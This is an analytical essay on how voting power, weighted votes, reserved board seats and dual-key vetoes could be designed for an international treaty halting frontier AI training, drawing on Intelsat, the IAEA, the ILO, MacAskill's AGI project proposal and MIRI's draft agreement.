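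Gelman and colleagues conclude that a fair weight is much closer to proportional to population than to proportional to its square root. Their evidence against the square-root law is strong, but it is less relevant to the five-state example, because they measured how close elections are inside each jurisdiction and kept an approximation based on the coin model for votes among jurisdictions. Their general criticism still applies, because *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) shows that every index depends on a statistical model of how members vote, even when it is defined only in terms of combinations.

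### States that vote in blocs

Governments' votes are even less like independent coin tosses than citizens' votes are, because governments have allies, depend on one another for chips and protection, and would all be reading much the same safety evidence before a vote on lifting a halt. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013), a mathematical paper that sets out the assumptions behind both indices, accepts that real votes are often not independent.

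The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis (1999) take the criticism further in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* They argue that the indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that produce unstable results. They also argue that no index can capture the advantage of setting the agenda. This advantage could be large in a halt treaty. A drafter might well let only an expert body put proposals to a vote, in which case A's 75 votes could not lift the halt until that body made a proposal.

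Alliances can change a state's power without changing its votes. In the five-state example, when lifting the halt takes 85 per cent, A can do without B only if C, D and E all agree. If E always votes with B, perhaps because it buys its chips there, A cannot reach 85 per cent without B. B then has a veto that its votes alone do not provide, and A and B hold the same dual key as they would at a threshold of 86 per cent.

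Suppose instead that C, D and E promise always to vote together, as one member with 10 votes. A can then lift the halt with either B or the bloc. The Banzhaf shares become 60 per cent for A, 20 for B and 20 for the bloc. B loses almost half of its share because of a pact it did not join, and the bloc has more than the 15.8 per cent its members held in total when they voted separately. A pact can also reduce its members' combined power. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that in the Council of 1958, the swing probabilities of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but a bloc of all three would have had a probability of 0.75. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) builds known blocs into a power index, using the constituencies in which IMF members share a director.

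Averages over all combinations can also hide the case that matters most. Suppose that A wants to resume training and B does not. With a threshold of 80 per cent, A needs two of the three small states, so each of them would decide the outcome in half of the possible cases, four times as often as Penrose's measure suggests. At 85, A needs all three, so any one of them can block the decision. At 86, their votes make no difference. If the treaty is supposed to let other states arbitrate between two rivals, the drafters should look at this case rather than the average.

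Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a definition of power that allows for such cases. A voter's power is the probability that a proposal passes if that voter supports it, minus the probability that it passes if the voter opposes it. The calculation can use any probabilities that seem realistic, not just those of a coin toss.

Another assumption about how members vote leads back to the Shapley–Shubik index. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes a model in which each proposal has an acceptability, p, between 0 and 1, and every member supports it with probability p. Some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost nobody, so members tend to agree. If all values of p are equally likely, the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome equals its Shapley–Shubik index. The paper prefers this index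 for the EU because its members have similar preferences. The model might also fit a vote to lift a halt if governments mostly disagreed about the same body of evidence, but it would fit less well if they disagreed about who would gain.

The choice of model can matter a great deal in a treaty with many members. In an example from Petróczy, one voter has 20 per cent of the votes, 200 equal small voters share the rest, and a simple majority decides. The large voter has 97.7 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index and 24.9 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index. If the small voters each vote independently at random, their votes nearly cancel out and the large voter almost always decides the result. If they tend to agree, they often decide it without the large voter. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing Leech's finding that it better matches the observed influence of large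 shareholders in companies.

The indices also have some experimental support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, researchers gave people blocks of votes and let them bargain in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power participants turned out to have, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But the researchers designed the experiment to remove outside political influences, so it cannot answer Garrett and Tsebelis's objection that those influences decide what happens.

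### What the indices can show a drafter

Defenders of the indices mostly claim that they describe a voting rule, not that they predict outcomes. *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (Leech 2003) describes the method as a way to study the properties of a voting system. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. The EU's four largest members had ten votes each under the rules of 1995, and nobody thought this gave them equal diplomatic influence. For a treaty that might last decades, under governments and alliances nobody can foresee, it is reasonable to ask how much voting power the rule itself gives each member.

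Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, reject even this use. They argue that if all possible states of the world are treated as equally likely, the results depend heavily on how one divides up the possibilities. This is a good reason not to put much weight on the difference between, say, 47 and 55 per cent for A. But it does not affect the most useful findings, because whether a state is a dictator, a dummy or the holder of a veto follows from adding up votes, without probabilities. Gelman and colleagues themselves describe a body whose members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where simple majority rule gives the member with 2 votes no influence and the other three equal influence.

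Such a check would also show a drafter how fragile a rule is. Suppose the required majority is 85 per cent and B's compute rises from 15 units to 16. The total is now 101, and the other four states hold only 84.2 per cent of it, so B gains a veto. C, D and E become dummies, although their holdings have not changed. If a treaty updated its weights every year, the distribution of power could change several times without anyone voting to change it.

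When votes are redistributed, a member can even lose votes and gain power. Petróczy cites a proof that such a redistribution is always possible in a weighted system with seven or more members. An earlier study of a proposed change at the IMF found 38 countries that would lose votes and gain power.

Petróczy suggests fixing the mismatch by adjusting the required majority, which is easier to change than the weights. At the IMF, a majority of 58 or 59 per cent brings power closest to votes, and at 58 per cent no member's power differs from its share of the votes by more than 3 per cent of that share. This does not work in the five-state example, where one state has three-quarters of the compute and no required majority makes power match votes. The sum of the gaps between votes and power is smallest at a required majority of 76 to 78 per cent, and even then B has only 5.3 per cent of the power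 with 15 per cent of the votes.

Leech proposes working backwards instead. Members decide how much power each should have, and a computer adjusts the votes until the index gives that result. For decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes, the procedure gave the United States 69.78 per cent of the votes so that it would have 17.55 per cent of the power. Almost no government would accept a treaty with that share of the votes in it. The procedure can match its targets closely with 178 members, but it may miss them with five, because power can be divided among five states in only a limited number of ways. Drafters of a small agreement would do better to list the combinations of states that ought to be able to lift the halt, and then look for votes and a required majority that allow those combinations and no others.

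## Votes in proportion to investment or output

Governments have also tied a state's votes to how much it invests in a joint project or how much it produces. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, used investment. The European Coal and Steel Community gave a special role to its largest producers. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a version of Intelsat that would build advanced AI and bar its members from training frontier models elsewhere.

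### Intelsat's American majority

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia concluded an interim agreement that founded Intelsat. Each member agreed to pay a percentage of the costs, called its quota, owned the same percentage of the satellites, and had a number of votes equal to its quota.

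The British text of the treaty, Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 votes out of 100, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Existing members' quotas shrank in proportion when new countries joined, but the newcomers' combined share could not exceed 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the starting American share at 60.1 per cent, which is probably a slip, because a share of that size could have fallen to just under half.

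The quotas followed estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided, so the United States could settle any ordinary matter alone. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, charges, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 more votes in favour than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 votes at the start. The United States therefore needed 12.5 votes from the other members, who had only 39 between them and could not pass such a decision without it.

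The United States needed 12.5 votes besides its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so it also needed some European support. The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could block a decision if they all voted together, but on the matters most urgent for getting the system running they could do so for only 60 days. After that the requirement fell to 8.5 votes, which the three countries could just supply. American negotiators had insisted on including them as a counterweight to Europe. Any newcomer would have pushed the three below 8.5, although its own votes could then have made up the difference.

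### Why Washington accepted limits

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the interim agreement existed. According to Forethought's history, the US government committed to an international system without consulting other countries or having much idea of how it would work.

Its main motive was the Cold War. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race but behind in communications satellites, and the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. A system that Washington imposed would have been worse propaganda. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which was planning satellites in lower orbits that would mainly have served rich countries.

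Washington needed some consent from other countries in any case, because they had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each nation had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They settled for some influence over important decisions and a promise to renegotiate. American officials expected the later terms to be less favourable to the United States and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They also kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected demands for one vote per nation.

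The interim agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target date for a permanent one, but its terms stayed in force until the permanent agreement replaced them in February 1973. The United States therefore kept its majority for three more years.

### Votes that followed use

Under the permanent rules, known as the definitive agreements, each member's investment share was supposed to match its share of the system's traffic. A governing board member's votes equalled the part of its investment share that came from international public telecommunications and certain other services, according to the treaty text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. A country could gain votes by using the satellites more, without the years of bargaining needed to change IMF quotas. The United States could have no more than 40 per cent of the votes whatever its use, and COMSAT had stopped managing the system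 by 1979.

Substantive decisions of the board needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, however many votes those governors held. This account comes from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that drew much of its information from conversations with language models. If the survey is right, the United States no longer had a veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could keep its opponents below two-thirds, but it needed three other governors on its side to stop a decision from passing under the second rule.

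The change ended American control without breaking up the organisation. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade, then lost business to regional systems and fibre-optic cables. It became a private company in 2001. Its best-known successes, the first satellite in 1965 and worldwide coverage in 1969, came under the interim rules.

Those successes are harder to credit to the voting system. Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model, but according to its own history of the organization, members took most decisions unanimously. The United States also controlled the rockets that put the satellites into orbit. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power may accept limits on its votes, but weaker evidence that the limits changed many decisions.

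### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes a single international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four have important roles in making chips. China and Taiwan could join later.

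Votes would follow equity, the shares that members own in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 |

A country would be in good standing if it did not train models above a set limit without permission and did not attack members. These countries would share half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half in proportion to population.

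Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If even one founder with an average share voted against, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

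The United States could also get that help without any founder. It needs 14.7 points, and the later investors could have up to 23. The summary of MacAskill's plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out. Under the draft, the eight other founders could all vote against a major decision and still lose by 85 to 15. The omission may be an oversight, but any real protection for the founders depends on this condition.

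Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. The same would be true before any of the 23 per cent had been sold, unless the treaty counted unsold shares.

The plan contains something close to an AI halt, because members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model would not learn to automate AI research. The project could change this limit, and the draft's list of major decisions includes neither changing the limit nor approving a run. The list is not exhaustive, and a lawyer might argue that a new limit would be a treaty amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority. But on the plainest reading, the United States could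 raise the limit by itself.

MacAskill relies on technical controls as well as votes. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so even a founder with 1 per cent of the votes could in effect veto continued training. The project would also encrypt each model's parameters and divide them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

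The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people and would start with 67 per cent of the equity. In the footnoted version of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that it under-represents most of humanity but argues that it may be the best feasible option, because the United States would not accept less influence. He has also become more hesitant about the project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI do what people intend.

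### Coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1951, gave each government one vote in its Council but gave large producers a special role. Under Article 28 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951), a majority had to include at least one state that produced 20 per cent or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the Council split three to three on a proposal from the High Authority, the Community's independent executive, the proposal passed if the Authority kept to it after a second reading and two such states had voted for it.

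The article did not name the large producers, but only West Germany and France qualified at the time. Neither could block a majority decision alone, because the other could supply the required vote. Together they could block any decision, and with one more government they could pass the High Authority's proposals.

The Saar, a coal and steel region whose output had counted as French, joined West Germany in 1957, and a later version of the article lowered the 20 per cent requirement to one-sixth. A rule that uses a measure instead of naming states can adapt when production moves, but members can also adjust the measure to keep the same states in the group.

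### Using these rules to end a ban

The table applies the rules to the five-state example, with compute holdings in place of satellite quotas, equity or coal and steel. It treats all five states as founders.

| Rule | Who can lift the halt | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, first 60 days | A and B | A, B |
| Intelsat, after 60 days | A and B, or A with C, D and E | A |
| MacAskill's draft treaty | A | A |
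| MacAskill's summary | A and any three others | A |
| Coal and Steel Community | A and any two others | A |

A has a veto under every rule, but the number of other states it needs to lift the halt ranges from none to three. Its veto is most fragile under the Coal and Steel Community rule, where every majority must include A because only A has at least 20 per cent of the compute. If B increased its holdings from 15 units to 21.25, B would also reach 20 per cent, and B, C and D could lift the halt without A, even if A kept all its chips.

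The definitive Intelsat rules do not work with only five members, because "all but three" would let any two lift the halt.

The 60-day rule made sense for satellites because all the members wanted the system and delay would hurt them. A halt is meant to cause delay. Copying the rule would turn B's veto into a two-month wait, after which A could go ahead with the three small states even if no one had answered B's safety concerns.

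A state that lost a vote at Intelsat also risked little. It had to pay only its share of an estimated $200 million. If the project cost more, it could refuse to contribute further and accept a smaller quota, and it could leave on three months' notice after settling its debts. As at the IMF, the members that had put in the most money had the most to lose. A state that voted against lifting a halt could not limit its losses this way if a newly trained model helped someone make a weapon that spread across borders.

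Losing a member is a greater problem for a halt than for a joint project. Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union, whose rival network remained small, and MacAskill's project might likewise succeed without China. A halt would have to include B, even if the founders would rather work without B, because B could break the halt.

The weights would also be difficult to keep up to date. Members of Intelsat kept using satellites, and the steelworks kept producing, but under a halt nobody could legally invest in frontier training runs or produce new frontier models. The treaty would have to either use figures from before the halt, which would reward the states that had raced hardest, or count something the halt still allowed, such as spending on safety research.

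The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat only after securing the decision it cared about most, to put the satellites in geostationary orbit. There they would stay above the same point on the Earth and could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations. In a halt treaty, the equivalent early decision could be the first resumption. MacAskill's draft would replace its interim terms five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner, so the American majority could last through the entire period in which members decided whether to build AGI.

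## Board seats for the most technologically advanced states

A treaty can also favour leading states without giving them extra votes, by guaranteeing them seats on the small council that makes decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, has done this since 1957. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has done so since 1919. A halt would probably need a council too, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes one.

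### How the IAEA fills its Board

The IAEA's roughly 180 member states meet once a year in a General Conference, and a 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency the rest of the time. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced" in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium. If any of eight world regions has no member among these ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. There are currently 13 designated members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, 20 of them under fixed regional quotas. Those 20 cannot stand again for the following term, while designated members can be designated again every year.

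Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against the resolution (Reuters, in the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026)).

The 13 designated members can still block a decision that needs two-thirds if they vote together, since 12 votes against are enough when all 35 governors vote. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, reports that Belgium told the Board in 1985 that no reform of its membership had any chance without a "blocking third".

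### "Most advanced" in practice

The Statute contains no measure of nuclear advancement, so the Board uses its own judgement to designate the most advanced states, and the list has changed very little. A preparatory commission chose the first ten in 1957, as the most advanced globally or in their regions, and all ten were on the list again in 1973, when West Germany and Italy joined them. Latin America's place went to Brazil in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil in 1973. Each time the other country held an elected seat, so the two seem to have taken turns rather than been ranked by nuclear advancement. In 1969 the United States described the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members", and Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

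Governments have tried several times to replace this judgement with a formula. In 1982 Spain proposed designating the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, and projected that 20 members would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, so the Board would have grown as reactors spread. In 1988 a working group compared distributing seats by six factors: each region's number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, output of source materials, and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group that began work in 1995 won fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them.

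The lack of a formula has caused little trouble when a state obviously belonged. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend a tenth place for the most advanced states worldwide, which gave China a seat. By then, members had spent seven years failing to agree on a few more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

### How South Africa lost its seat

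South Africa held the designated seat for Africa until 1977. It had a large uranium industry and, from 1971, a pilot enrichment plant. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review the designation, because the apartheid regime "totally lacks any claim to be representative" of Africa (IAEA, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976).

South Africa protested on the same day. In the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), it argued that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, source materials and geography, a reading of Article VI that was hard to fault. It also warned that departing from the Statute would endanger the agency.

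In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, as the most advanced member in Africa, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984). Egypt had one small research reactor, so the Board plainly decided on political grounds while keeping the technical wording. The General Conference had already elected Egypt to the Board in 1976 for two years.

The agency had good moral reasons for removing South Africa from the Board, but it also lost contact with the one African state that was building nuclear weapons. The General Conference rejected the South African delegate's credentials in 1979, and by 1984 the country had not tried to attend again. Inspectors then had access to only two of its facilities. In 1993 its president disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. The weapons programme began before South Africa lost its seat in 1977, so the removal did not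 cause it. South Africa returned to a designated seat after apartheid ended and chaired the Board in 2016–17 (MyPressportal, *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair*, 2017).

The members of a halt might similarly want to remove an AI power that had invaded a neighbour. But they would need that state's compliance, so excluding it would harm the halt more than excluding South Africa harmed the IAEA.

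### An enlargement that has waited since 1999

Changing the number of seats has been even harder than agreeing on who should fill them. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of all members have accepted it and 90 per cent of those voting have confirmed a list that assigns every member to a region.

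By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the amendment to Article VI of the IAEA Statute (IAEA (2025)). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more acceptances since then, by Niger and Senegal. At about two a year, the remaining 50 would take 25 years. The required number also rises as states join the agency, and was 96 in 2007.

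The list assigning states to regional groups does not exist either, mainly because Arab governments will not accept Israel in the Middle East group. When Mayhew asked several governments whether there was a draft, some replied that even having one would be too sensitive, and others that there were several. Twelve states belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan was also excluded for more than 30 years, until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

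### India and "chief industrial importance"

The ILO's founders faced the same problem in 1919. The Treaty of Versailles reserved eight of the 12 government seats on the ILO's Governing Body for the states "of chief industrial importance". A committee drew up the first list by comparing countries on measures such as industrial population, horsepower and length of railways. Some of these were ratios to population or area, which counted against large, mostly rural countries, and the list included Switzerland but not India.

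India protested. It had about 20 million workers in industry, mining and transport, and one of the longest railway networks in the world. Under the treaty, the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, settled such disputes. In 1922 it approved a new list that included India and Canada but left out Switzerland. The Council's four permanent members (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) were all on the list themselves, so it was not neutral. Still, India could appeal to a body other than the one whose seats were in dispute, and it won within three years.

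The ILO now reserves ten of its 28 government seats, for Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Governing Body decides which states qualify, but only after an impartial committee has examined the question. Belgium and Canada have lost the reserved seats they held in 1922, which suggests that outside review makes a criterion easier to reapply. Members approved an amendment in 1986 to abolish the reserved seats, but at least five of the ten states that hold them must ratify it, and fewer than five had done so in 2025.

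### Lists that never reopen

The IAEA and the ILO can reconsider which states qualify, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 fixes the list by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by just over two years. India tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

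The UN Charter lists the five permanent members of the Security Council by name instead of setting a criterion for membership. It still calls two of them "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the seats have passed to Beijing and to Russia. All five must ratify any amendment. Forethought's survey of voting structures describes the Council's voting rule as a bargain in which the permanent members insisted on vetoes and everyone else on a large majority, now nine votes out of 15.

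With a fixed date, no state can gain status by racing to qualify afterwards. If the NPT had granted privileges to any state that tested a bomb, it would have rewarded the behaviour it was meant to prevent. But a date also encourages states to rush while negotiators are still discussing it. If governments expected a halt to reserve seats for states that had completed a frontier training run by a certain day, some would start one. In 1969 Pakistan proposed making the nuclear-weapon states the only permanent members of the IAEA's Board, but the proposal gained little support.

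An open criterion lets the council's membership change as the world does, but only if someone is willing to apply it against a current member. When sitting members choose their successors, as at the IAEA, an open criterion can differ little from a closed list.

### Which states are most advanced in AI?

A halt treaty that copied Article VI would have to define "most advanced in AI." The four obvious measures are the models a state's developers have trained, the chips it holds, its capacity to make chips, and its research output.

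Counting models gives the shortest list of states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats the United States and China as the only hosts of frontier developers, based on estimates of training compute as of July 2026 and a threshold of 10^26 operations taken from a Californian law. France and Canada come closest, but their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below the threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 would probably add France to the list.

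The table shows how five hard cases would fare if there were about six seats. The entries are rough judgements, because no agreed ranking exists for any of the criteria.

| State | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Chips held | Chip-making | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| United Kingdom | Disputed | Perhaps | No | Yes |
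| Gulf states (UAE, Saudi Arabia) | No | Probably | No | No |

The Netherlands qualifies only because of ASML's lithography machines. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and it ranks very high on AI patents per person, though much lower on total research. The choice between totals and ratios can decide whether a state qualifies, as India found at the ILO.

The United Kingdom's position depends on which models count as British. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. The Gulf states are building large data centres, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but American companies will use many of the chips. Their rank therefore depends on the attribution rule, which assigns each chip to a state.

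Taiwan might not be able to take a seat, because China and most other governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA recognised Beijing as China's only representative in 1971, and Taiwan lost its membership, although the agency still inspects nuclear sites there. Inspectors enforcing a halt could likewise visit Taiwan's factories without Taiwan having any say in the rules.

The best criterion depends on why the treaty reserves seats. If the purpose is to keep in the treaty those states that could break the halt, a state's models and chips are the better guides. If it is to secure enforcement, chip-making matters more, because suppliers can withhold new hardware. Research output is a weak guide to either, but it may indicate which states can judge safety evidence. The United Kingdom has a good claim on that basis, because its AI Security Institute tests the leading models.

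Counting models would in practice freeze the list during the halt, because no member could legally train a new model to qualify. The other three measures could still be reapplied.

The IAEA's founders gave suppliers their own board seats. Until 1973, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, all producers of source materials, shared two designated seats, and a supplier of technical assistance held a third. During the negotiations, Belgium argued that the agency could not exist without the producers, while Denmark warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Belgium's argument would be stronger for AI chips than it was for uranium, because far fewer countries can supply them. Japan, which makes much of the equipment and material that chip factories use, could share two such seats with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

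### What a reserved seat is worth

A reserved seat matters only if there are more members than seats. If A, B, C, D and E all sat on the council with one vote each, reserving places for A and B would change nothing. Suppose instead that 45 states without significant compute have also joined the halt, and that a council of five decides when to lift it. A and B have reserved seats, and the other 48 members elect the remaining three.

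Under simple majority, the three elected members, even with no chips, can lift the halt or keep it in force against the wishes of A and B. Each member's vote decides the result in 6 of the 16 ways the other four can vote, or 37.5 per cent, and A's 75 units of compute do not increase that figure. If lifting the halt requires two-thirds, it takes four votes, so A and B can block it together but not alone.

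The three elected members could also outvote B on which state was most advanced and designate C instead, much as the IAEA's Board designated Egypt. To secure its seat, B would need a closed list or an outside judge.

A council member can count on hearing inspectors' reports, questioning the officials who wrote them, and having a chance to change a proposal before the vote. A state can also have these benefits without a vote. After the IAEA's General Conference had repeatedly failed to elect an African state to the Board, Ghana and Tunisia attended Board meetings from 1962 with every right of a member except voting. A few governors called this "second-class membership".

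Information would probably be less useful to A and B than to the others, because A and B would have their own satellites and intelligence agencies. It would be most useful to a state like E, which might otherwise have to rely on A's account of what B was doing.

Russia and China can tolerate losing a vote at the IAEA partly because its decisions mostly restrict other countries. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear material under inspection. A vote on an AI halt would restrict A and B most, so the Board's long history is weak evidence that they would accept equal votes and no veto.

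Another treaty can nevertheless give a Board seat a veto. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of its parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and every other party that is on the IAEA's Board when the amendment circulates. A state with no reactors can therefore block a change to the NPT while serving a two-year term on the Board. If a halt treaty used the same clause for changes to its training limit, any of the three elected members could block a change to the limit, and A and B would have a strong reason to care who won the next election.

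## Requiring the consent of both the United States and China

A and B could avoid depending on such elections by holding a dual key, so that the halt ends only when both agree. The American Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain between 1959 and 1963 worked this way. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and neither could launch a missile alone.

In the five-state example, if A and B hold a dual key, 8 of the 32 combinations of votes lift the halt, just as with weighted votes when the required majority was 86 per cent. But weighted votes produce a dual key only if the states' holdings happen to produce one, and a few more chips in one state can undo it. If the rule names the two states, they keep their keys whatever their holdings, so nobody has to count chips to know who decides, and neither state gains votes by buying more.

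The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction.

### MIRI's council of two

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. The council would appoint the technical body's head, the Director-General, for four years, with the power to recall them.

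The council would make all its "proactive" decisions by consensus, so a proposal would fail unless both governments agreed to it. Either government could also veto any decision by the technical body.

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount a thousand H100s could complete in about 12 days at full speed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. Sixteen H100s could complete 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The developer must submit its code and give supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The rule applies in every member state, so a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

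If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could act alone to immediately change the training limit, the size at which a group of chips comes under monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either government could end it by withholding its approval.

Lifting the halt would require an amendment, which would take effect as soon as the council's two members, the United States and China, agreed. Other member states could submit recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The council could also invite states to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote. The United States and China alone would decide whether the conditions for lifting the restrictions had been met. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions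 that include several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

A member that disagreed could leave on 12 months' notice, three times the period that Finke proposes. During that year it would have to give up its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines, or make them unusable. If it later seemed to be building superintelligence, other members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. Most states would lose a great deal by leaving on these terms, but nobody could easily impose the terms on the United States or China.

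### From a council of fifteen to a council of two

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The Board in fact belongs to the IAEA, which is more than a decade older than the NPT. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges this. That text is an earlier version of the agreement, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The council resembles the Board in its tasks, since both oversee inspectors and appoint the official in charge of them. But the Board's 35 members have one vote each, and none has a veto.

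Scher and colleagues also cite a better precedent, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as START, which left verification to the parties. Those treaties restricted only the signatories' own weapons, so other states had little claim to a vote. MIRI's agreement would use the same method for a ban that applies to everyone.

The earlier draft was much closer to the IAEA. It gave each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a seat on a 15-member council, and the other ten seats went to members elected from different regions. Every member had one vote. The table compares the two drafts and shows what would happen under the later one if the United States and China disagreed.

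| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft | If the two disagree (November draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the training limit | Majority of the council | Both states | The limit stays |
| Lower the limit for more than 30 days | Majority of the council | Both states | The old limit returns |
| Exempt a particular large run | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either state vetoes | No exemption |
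| Start a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency, or 30 days without a reply | Inspectors of both states | The run does not start |
| Pause a run already under way | The agency | Technical body, unless either state vetoes | The run continues |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Majority of the council | Both states | No inspection |
| Change the treaty's purposes | All members | Both states | No change |

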